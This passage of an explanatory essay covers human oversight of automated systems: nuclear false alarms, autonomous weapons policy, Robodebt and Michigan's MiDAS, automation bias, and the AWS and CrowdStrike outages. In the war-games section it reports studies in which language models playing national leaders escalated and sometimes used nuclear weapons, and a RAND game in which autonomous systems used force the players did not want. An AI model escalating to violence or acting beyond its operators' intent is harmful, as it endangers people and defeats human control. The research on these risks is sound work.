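Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow when its computers reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds near a missile base in Montana, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The Soviet Union had just put its early-warning satellites into service to extend its warning of an attack from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30.

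Petrov knew the system was new and flawed, and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radar operators told him they saw nothing. He later put the odds that the attack was real at about even, but he reported a false alarm. He decided in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*.

The popular claim that Petrov saved the world probably overstates his role, because an automatic alert had already gone to the general staff, and several levels of command stood between him and any decision to launch. Soviet plans also called for waiting to launch until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. His judgment still mattered, since nobody can be sure how his superiors would have reacted if he had confirmed the attack.

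Petrov had three advantages over the Patriot lieutenant: several more minutes, a separate set of radars to consult, and good reason to find the reported attack implausible. A single missile aimed at a radar was entirely plausible in Iraq.

American officers had shown three years earlier that time alone is not enough. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig, reconstructs the incident. At 2:25 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles, and 18 seconds later, 200. At 2:27 the duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines. A minute later the main warning centre reported that no sensor had detected an attack, but screens at other command posts then began to show missiles. At 2:49, although everyone apparently believed the data were false, an officer called a higher-level conference.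 An airborne command post in the Pacific took off before the alarm ended at 2:57.

A faulty chip costing 47 cents had inserted the digit 2 into messages that should have reported no missiles. The fault recurred three days later, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Podvig blames procedures that were based on the assumption that an attack might come at any moment and included no easy way to report that the equipment was behaving strangely. He concludes that a human in the loop guarantees little. Starting an engine is easy to reverse, so the officers' response to a doubtful warning gave them time to find the mistake.

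### Where weapons set the pace

The main objection to the flash war argument is that in many conflicts, most of the delay comes from the weapons rather than the decisions. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. A computer that chose to retaliate in a millisecond would be only a few minutes faster than a person, and its speed would leave no time to learn that the alarm was false. A country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack has little reason to hurry.

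This objection is strong for long-range nuclear weapons, but weaker for a country whose missiles sit in fixed silos. Its leaders may fear losing the missiles unless they launch within minutes. Automation could help them by detecting false alarms sooner. The year after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite that viewed the American missile fields from another angle, so that sunlight could not cause false readings from both angles at once.

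The objection fails where an attack arrives faster than a person can assess it:

- **Cyber operations.** Malicious code can reach a network in less than a second and spread before anyone notices.
- **Short-range weapons.** Rockets, drones and missiles launched nearby may leave a minute or less, as the Patriot crews believed they had.
- **Directed-energy weapons.** A laser beam arrives at the speed of light, although it may need several seconds to burn through its target.

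Fast and slow conflicts can also become linked. If automated cyber operations accidentally disrupted a country's early-warning network, its leaders might think that a nuclear strike was coming. They would still have the half hour of missile flight time to decide how to respond, but their information would be less reliable.

### What war games have found

No flash war has happened, so researchers have studied the possibility with games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes a game about a future crisis in East Asia. Human players represented the United States, Japan, South Korea, China and North Korea. Some let their forces' systems act autonomously to show resolve. The systems then used force in a situation that the players had not foreseen and in which they did not want to fight. This result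 supports Scharre's concern, but it comes from a single exploratory game whose organisers decided how the imaginary machines would behave.

In a more recent set of games, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a language model play eight imaginary nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. The models could choose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

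Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated this design with two simple adjustments that required no retraining, and escalation fell substantially. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), by Jensen and colleagues, tested seven models on 400 scenarios and found large differences in how readily they recommended force. A model's behavior in one game is therefore a poor predictor of how another model will behave, or even of how the same model will behave with different instructions.

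Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which suggests that time pressure can change a model's decisions, as it can a person's.

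These percentages do not estimate the chance of a real war. The designers chose the crises and the available actions, and Payne's rules included random accidents that could make an action more severe than the one the model chose. The games have no real casualties, and a model may treat them as fiction. All three companies have since released more capable models. The games also proceed in turns, with each side waiting for the other, so they cannot test the speed of interaction on which the flash war argument depends.

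Comparing models with people is more informative. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The two groups agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive and were sensitive to changes in the scenario. These differences are a good reason not to substitute a model for an experienced officer, though the experts were also only playing a game.

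### The rules on human control

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, so a weapon much like Patriot in automatic mode could avoid this review.

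The directive also requires weapons to operate within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise to stop or request further instructions. This is more precise than an earlier legal requirement for "positive human control" of air defences, a term that Hawley says was never clearly defined. In his experience, developers claimed to meet that requirement by having "a warm body" at the controls.

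The American government promised in its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China accepted a narrower principle in Biden and Xi's non-binding 2024 statement, which covers the decision but not the information behind it. The June 1980 alarm shows why this omission matters, since people were making the decisions then too.

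On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text. Governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

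### A trading halt for war

No organisation can halt two armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading by refusing every order. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a speed limit on war seemed appealing but that he did not know how to implement one.

Rivals could agree to make their systems pause automatically after a certain number of shots. But each would have to trust the other's software, whose settings an operator could change in seconds. An attacker might also launch a surprise strike and then trigger the pause to protect its forces. A government that expected a pause might hurry to strike before it began, as with the magnet effect in stock markets.

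A telephone line between governments helps only if they believe each other and have time to talk. Scharre notes that in 1983 Soviet leaders could have called Washington, but an American denial would have meant little, since the Americans would also have denied a real attack.

Michael Horowitz and Scharre made a more modest proposal in *AI and International Stability* (2021). They suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. Countries could agree, for instance, on how close their drones may come to one another's ships. This could prevent some of the accidents that might start a flash war, though it would not stop one that had already begun. Each side could also see whether the other was complying.

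ARI proposes certifying weapons before the military awards a contract, while their designs are still easy to change. Certification at that stage might have caught Patriot's tendency to mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, which testers already knew about. It would be less likely to catch radar interference in an unusual formation, or a reaction to enemy software that no tester had seen.

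A military can also limit its own weapons without anyone else's consent. Scharre compares a person who approves each shot to a circuit breaker, because one mistake cannot lead automatically to the next. His example is an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Its software blocks fire near friendly aircraft, and a person confirms every target.

Where there is no time for that, a battery could return to standby after a set number of launches and stay there until a person switched it back on. The number is hard to choose. Suppose a battery fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and must stop after four. If ten missiles arrive together, it engages two and leaves eight while the crew confirms that the attack is real. A limit of 20 would let it engage all ten, but would also allow 20 mistaken launches before anyone had to intervene. Commanders could set a low limit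 when many friendly aircraft are flying and raise it when they expect a massed attack. Even the strictest useful limit would not have saved White, because the battery's first two missiles killed him.

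## Robodebt: human review and repair when a machine decides about people

The Australian government had more than four years to recognise the mistake in Robodebt, its automated scheme for collecting welfare debts, whereas the Patriot crews had about a minute to recognise theirs. None of the Robodebt decisions was urgent, and the software was fast only in that it produced far more of them than the staff could check. The government unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation.

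A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), traces the scheme to a 2015 budget package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering overpaid benefits.

### How averaging created debts

Australian law bases these benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, and an employer could give the whole financial year as the period worked. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, compared these totals with the income people had declared. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given.

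Suppose Anna is out of work from July, when the Australian financial year begins, until December. She claims $500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. In January she starts a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year without giving her starting date. Under a simplified benefit rule, she can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

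| July to December | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

A 10 percent penalty raises the demand to $6,435, although Anna reported everything correctly. According to the agreed facts in a court test case, published by Victoria Legal Aid, the department multiplied a person's total income by the share of the year they spent on benefits, which is the same calculation put another way. Anna was on benefits for half the year, so this method assigns her $13,000 of earnings for months in which she earned nothing.

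The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, described a very similar case in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). A woman identified as Ms H left a job in November 2010, moved house and then claimed unemployment benefit. The software averaged her pay over the whole year and produced a debt of $5,874.53, which the department eventually reduced to zero.

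Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady income, but few recipients had one. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford reported in The Conversation that, among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments and about 5 percent of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had stable incomes. Averaging could also make a debt too small, and the department had never estimated how often it made debts too large or too small.

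### From 20,000 reviews to 783,000

The department had compared its records with tax data for years, finding roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so that seemed most likely to involve large overpayments. An officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, use legal powers to obtain payroll records from the employer, averaging income only as a last resort.

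Under Robodebt the department planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, 39 times the roughly 20,000 it had previously done in a year. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week. It saved work by no longer asking employers for records and by having recipients enter their own information online. It also began pursuing the smaller and less suspicious discrepancies that staff had previously set aside, so a larger share of the discrepancies it pursued could be expected to have innocent explanations.

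The recipient now had to disprove the debt. The department sent letters asking about earnings from up to five years earlier, though its website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. It left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

Many people never saw the letters, which went to old addresses or neglected online accounts. In 2015 trials, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact. Replying did not always prevent a false debt. One complainant to the Ombudsman, a casual security guard, confirmed his annual income because the figure was correct. The software then averaged it and calculated a debt of $3,777.43, although he owed nothing. By late January 2017, 76 percent of the people subject to the online system had debts based on averaging.

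Staff were still present but had little power to help. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* include a whistleblower's complaint that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. If so, the department had employees who could recognise false debts but prevented them from doing so.

Debts could fall sharply when an officer did look at the payslips. Five complainants whose cases Glenn investigated had debts totalling $16,211 before review and $1,210 afterwards. Because these people had reason to complain, their cases do not give an error rate for the whole scheme. They suggest, however, that the missing evidence was often obtainable, at least by someone who knew what to ask for.

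### Four years to stop

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, gave the first warning that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, a briefing to ministers stated that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that reached the cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

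By January 2017, the media had reported many false debts and a young man's suicide, and welfare organisations had explained to the minister what was wrong with averaging. The government responded by attacking its critics. The Commission concluded that the government should instead have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at that point.

Several kinds of human review then failed to stop the scheme. In his April 2017 report, Glenn criticised the confusing letters and the burden on recipients but judged the debts accurate on the information available. The Commission later found that the two departments had deceived his office, partly by concealing the 2014 legal advice. Ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

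Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The software therefore kept making the same mistake in other people's cases.

In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice said that the law did not permit averaging of this kind, but nobody asked the firm to finish it. In 2019 two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling. But the government also consulted its senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, who confirmed in September that averaged income could not establish a debt without further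 evidence. On November 19 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone, and it soon settled Amato's case with a court declaration that her debt had no valid basis.

Robodebt ran for about 52 months before it was stopped. If detection is dated to January 2017, the problem went unnoticed for 18 months, and the decision to stop took another 34. Halting the system required little more than an instruction, whereas the staff at Knight Capital wanted to stop the orders but did not know how.

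By January 2017, the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, and staff had handled about 100,000 cases under an earlier manual version. Even if every manual case had also ended in an unlawful debt, a decision that month would have spared more than half of the eventual 433,000 people.

### Refunds, settlements and lasting harm

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund what people had paid towards debts based on averaging and cancel what they still owed. The refunds came to $746 million for about 381,000 people. The government could make these refunds because it had records of who had paid and how much. Most of the financial loss was therefore recoverable, although some people had waited years to get their money back.

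Compensation took longer. The court approved a class action settlement of about $112 million in 2021, and group members received the money in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. Two group members sought to reopen the settlement.

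In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to another $548.5 million, including $475 million for compensation, with the rest for legal and administrative costs. Attorney-General Rowland, who announced the agreement in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, called it potentially the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The court approved it in June 2026.

About 116,000 people registered. Those from whom the government wrongly took money can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving further loss. People who had unlawful debts but lost no money can receive $1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them in another way. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, with a limit of $50,000 for psychiatric illness. The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, 13 years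 after the scheme began.

The two settlements could cost the government $660.5 million on top of refunds, or 88 cents for every dollar it unlawfully collected. This excludes the cost of running the scheme and the inquiry.

Money could not repair all the harm. The Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after receiving debts under the scheme. The 2025 settlement provides for people who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. Beach called the suffering "immeasurable and ongoing" and said no amount of money could be adequate.

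### Michigan's false fraud findings

The US state of Michigan made a related mistake with its unemployment insurance. In late 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared records and could find people guilty of fraud without anyone examining the case. By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 fraud cases. A state review of some of them found that 93 percent were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

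The unemployment appeals system could not keep up, and an appeal that takes months is a poor safeguard for someone who needs the money this week. A state audit found that the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 appeals in April 2015 (FOX 17, 2016).

In *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Robert Charette reported that a fuller review found 85 percent of 40,195 fraud findings by the software alone were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44 percent of those were wrong, so nearly 10,000 people were falsely accused despite human involvement. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human involvement may not explain the whole gap in error rates.

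### What the law now requires

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to audit them. Departments would have to explain their systems in plain language, publish the rules for experts to examine and give people a clear way to seek review. The commission also recommended suspending debt collection while someone disputes the debt, unless a law expressly allows collection to continue.

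An opinion article in The New Daily complained in April 2026 that the framework and the auditing body still did not exist. It described a newer assessment system in which a reviewer can order another assessment but must leave the final decision to the software. The legal scholar Terry Carney, whose criticisms of averaging had influenced one of the tribunal's rulings, is somewhat more positive about the reforms. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that they protect individuals better than before but do little about the political and organisational causes of such schemes.

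Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

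Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a decision can still count as "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "approve". For the review to count, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally makes the choice.

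Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the design of the system. Developers of "high-risk" AI must make it possible for the people overseeing it to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- interpret its output correctly, while remaining aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a button or a similar procedure.

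Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also requires logs. It does not generally require a person to approve each result, although two people must confirm a match in some uses of biometric identification.

These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. GDPR Article 22 applies in the meantime.

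A European system like Robodebt might fall outside the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the AI Act. The Act lists systems that grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits as high-risk, but its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as dividing an annual income by 26. Article 22 of the GDPR would be more useful because it applies to automated decisions whatever the technology. Its exception for decisions authorised by law would not apply if the law did not authorise them.

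### Whether reviewers catch errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that the evidence does not support the assumption behind them, that people are reasonably good at oversight. He also argues that nominal oversight can make a bad system seem acceptable and shift blame to the employees who operate it. Chiodo and colleagues gave a similar warning about people who can only stop a system.

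An automated aid can reduce people's attention. In an experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students performed a simulated flying task, some with a computer that prompted them to respond to events and some with only the instruments. The computer was usually right. When it gave no prompt for an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When it gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases.

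Wrong suggestions also mislead experienced people, though less often. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80 percent of scans when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Both studies used artificial situations with more errors, or more serious ones, than people might expect at work.

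In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*). The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and the last group were civil servants. The results suggest that reviewers do not give advice extra weight because it comes from a machine, but they do not establish that reviewers would notice bad advice from either source.

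The most encouraging evidence for human review comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused software to miscalculate some of its estimates of the risk to children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when its score was wrong. They had listened to the caller and could consult other records, so they had independent reasons to doubt the score. A Centrelink officer who saw only a person's total annual income and a debt calculated by averaging it would have had no independent reason to doubt the debt.

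The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, warned in its 2025 report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* that common assumptions about oversight are too optimistic, and followed the report with a checklist in 2026. Checking that reviewers have training and an override button is useful, but an agency can also measure their performance by planting known errors in their work. If 50 of 1,000 files contain a planted error and the reviewers correct 20 of them, they have missed 60 percent of the planted errors. Green would require this kind of evidence before a government adopts a system whose safety depends on reviewers.

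Staff, tribunal members and lawyers repeatedly noticed the error in Robodebt, but none of them could stop the scheme, so the failure was not mainly one of attention. Better training in how to question a computer would have made little difference to officials who did not want to hear about the error.

### Review before or after the decision

Checking every case before it takes effect requires a great many people. Robodebt's planned 783,000 reviews a year come to about 3,130 per working day. If each reviewer spends six hours a day on cases, the number needed depends on how thorough the review is:

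| Time per case | Hours of review a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 104 | 18 |
| 30 minutes | 1,566 | 261 |
| 3 hours | 9,396 | 1,566 |

In two minutes, a reviewer can only glance at a screen and approve it, a habit that approval prompts for AI agents can also encourage. Three hours might be enough to obtain and examine payroll records. If a reviewer costs $100,000 a year, the three-hour reviews would cost about $157 million, compared with the average of $340 million a year that the government expected its package to save. The department could have afforded proper review if those savings were real, and if they were not, the cost of checking would have been a good reason to pursue fewer small discrepancies.

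Some scholars doubt that a person should decide every case. Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) argues that people also make biased and inconsistent decisions, and that a right to a well-designed and well-tested machine decision might serve those affected better. Green also wants to shift attention from individual reviewers to institutions, which would have to justify a system publicly before using it.

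In practice, this approach could combine testing, monitoring, an automatic halt and quick correction. Suppose that, before demanding any money, the department had randomly sampled 400 debts from the first week's 20,000 letters and spent three hours checking each one. This would have taken 40 reviewers a week. The scheme could have paused automatically if more than 5 percent of the sampled debts, or 20, were wrong. If even one in ten of all the debts had been wrong, the sample would probably have contained about 40 false debts, twice the limit.

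A sample will usually reveal a fault that affects many people but will often miss a rare one. If the software wronged one person in 1,000, a sample of 400 would probably include none of them, but the scheme would still harm about 780 people a year. They would need an easy way to appeal. The agency would also have to look for similar cases whenever an appeal succeeded, which the Australian department failed to do.

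The halt would have to be automatic or controlled by someone independent of the minister. The department already had a warning from the 2015 trials. The Commission calculated that if the trial results held for the full scheme, 60 percent of reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Managers focused on the number of reviews and the savings, and went ahead.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way. A machine can never be in that position, so in their view accuracy and quick repair are not enough. The Royal Commission also believed that a trustworthy system needs "human agency at its centre", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

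This argument is most persuasive for decisions that involve blame, such as MiDAS's findings of fraud, because a person accused of dishonesty has an interest in explaining themselves to someone who can understand. The argument is less persuasive for a routine payment increase, which few recipients would want to wait for an official to approve.

In the United States, whether officials must offer a hearing before stopping someone's benefits depends partly on the hardship that person could face while waiting for one. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before welfare payments ended, because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on until the appeal. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed officials to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing later, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need. The Court weighed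 the person's interest, the risk of error and the burden on the government of a better procedure.

By this reasoning, Robodebt's software could find discrepancies and send polite requests for information, since a mistaken letter is fairly easy to correct. A person with access to payroll records would have to confirm the debt before the department added a penalty, called in debt collectors or reduced anyone's benefit. If the recipient did not answer, the department would try another address or ask the employer rather than treat silence as proof. Waiting would delay collection and perhaps leave some debts uncollected, but taking $200 from someone who needs it for rent can make them lose their home, and a refund three years later will not restore it.

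## The Amazon and CrowdStrike outages: quick correction and slow recovery

The Australian government took years to stop Robodebt. When faults disabled much larger computer systems in July 2024 and October 2025, engineers corrected each one within three hours, but many customers waited far longer for service to return. Restoring service requires repairing the damage a fault has done as well as correcting the fault itself.

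### How Amazon's database lost its address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Many of its customers, and many of its own services, depend on a database service called DynamoDB. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. A service this large has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and automated processes update them too often for a person to approve each change.

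At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, this automation removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how. A program called the Planner draws up lists of addresses, known as plans. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the newest plan into effect. Two of them, here called A and B, collided:

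1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began applying it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them.
3. Enactor A finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced B's plan with its own, much older one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start.
4. Enactor B began its routine clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted A's plan, which was now in use, and all the addresses disappeared.

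Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when processes finish in a particular order. Deleting the active plan left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a new plan, so the automation could not repair the damage. Having three Enactors protected AWS against the failure of one, but this problem blocked all three.

Engineers started investigating immediately and traced the problem to DNS at 12:38 a.m. By 1:15 they had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools they needed for the rest of the work. They restored the addresses by hand at 2:25, and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded stored copies of the empty record.

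### Why the backlog outlasted the fault

By then the fault had spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers. A management program checks each physical server every few minutes to maintain a "lease" on it, and AWS can start new virtual computers only on servers with a current lease. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases expired while it was unreachable. Virtual computers already running kept working, but customers could not start new ones.

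When DynamoDB came back, the management program had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out before they finished. It then queued more attempts, which led to what AWS calls "congestive collapse".

Suppose 3,000 servers need leases and the program can process 100 attempts a minute. Each attempt expires after 10 minutes, and the program then adds a new one to the queue. In the first 10 minutes it grants 1,000 leases. The other 2,000 attempts expire, and 2,000 new ones join the queue behind them. If the program has to process expired attempts before discarding them, it spends the next 20 minutes clearing them, and by then the new attempts have expired too. Every 10 minutes 2,000 attempts arrive and the program clears 1,000, so the queue keeps growing and no more servers get leases. If engineers empty the queue and admit only 1,000 attempts every 10 minutes, the remaining 2,000 servers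 get their leases within 20 minutes.

AWS's engineers did something similar, but they had no established procedure for this situation and tried several other remedies first. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new work and restarting some of the management machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease.

This exposed another backlog, because new virtual computers needed network settings and many updates were already waiting. Even an orderly queue can take much longer to clear than it took to build up. If a system can process 1,000 updates a minute and normally receives 900, a two-hour stoppage leaves 108,000 waiting. The system can clear only 100 of these a minute while keeping up with new updates, so it needs 18 hours to catch up.

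Some new machines then went into service before their delayed network settings arrived, which caused healthy equipment to fail an automatic safety check. The system removed the equipment, put it back when the next check succeeded, and sometimes removed it again. The additional load slowed the checks, which caused the system to withdraw more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic withdrawals, and the healthy equipment returned to service.

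EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 p.m., and AWS says the whole event ended at 2:20 p.m. Some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, waited until 4:05 the next morning for it to recover.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches companies' computers for signs of attack. Senior vice president Adam Meyers testified in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025) that the company sends Falcon small files describing suspicious behaviour 10 to 12 times a day. On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, it sent a faulty file to all its Windows customers at once.

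According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the type of file involved could refer to 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier files and the company's tests had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never tried to read it. The new file required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read it and went past the end of its list, into memory it should not have read. Because Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, this mistake crashed the whole computer.

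CrowdStrike replaced the bad file 78 minutes after releasing it, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Computers that connected later were safe. But Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the bad file had already affected about 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected computers ran essential services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call systems failed.

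Withdrawing the file did not restore these computers because each had its own copy. Falcon starts while Windows is still loading so that it can catch malicious software that does the same. An affected computer would restart, read the bad file and crash again, often before it could connect to the internet and download the good one. Some computers downloaded it after several restarts, and CrowdStrike recommended using a network cable because Wi-Fi takes longer to connect. Otherwise, somebody had to start the machine in a restricted mode, find and delete the file, and restart, following instructions such as Microsoft's *KB5042421*. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need a recovery key.

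If each repair took 15 minutes, a company with ten technicians would need 25 working hours, or just over three eight-hour shifts, to fix 1,000 crashed computers. If CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file in half the time, fewer computers might have crashed, but each one that did would have taken just as long to repair.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on July 22. By July 24, more than 97 percent of the usual number of Windows computers were in contact with CrowdStrike, and by July 29 about 99 percent were. The number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so 99 percent is close to normal. This doesn't show that the organisations using those computers were working normally.

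Some independent evidence comes from *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), in which Tully, Rao and colleagues scanned the internet services of 2,232 American hospitals and detected disruptions at 759. Fifty-eight percent of the services they timed recovered within six hours, but about 8 percent were out for more than 48. Of 1,098 disrupted services, 239 were directly related to patient care, including access to medical records and fetal monitoring. The scans could not show whether staff found workarounds or whether any patients were harmed.

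### Correction and recovery compared

| Time since the fault began | AWS, October 2025 | CrowdStrike, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers identified the cause | 50 minutes | Within 78 minutes |
| Engineers corrected it | 2 hours 37 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Service was largely normal | 14 hours 32 minutes | Just under 6 days (97 percent of computers) |
| Last reported stage of recovery | 28 hours 17 minutes | Just under 11 days (99 percent) |

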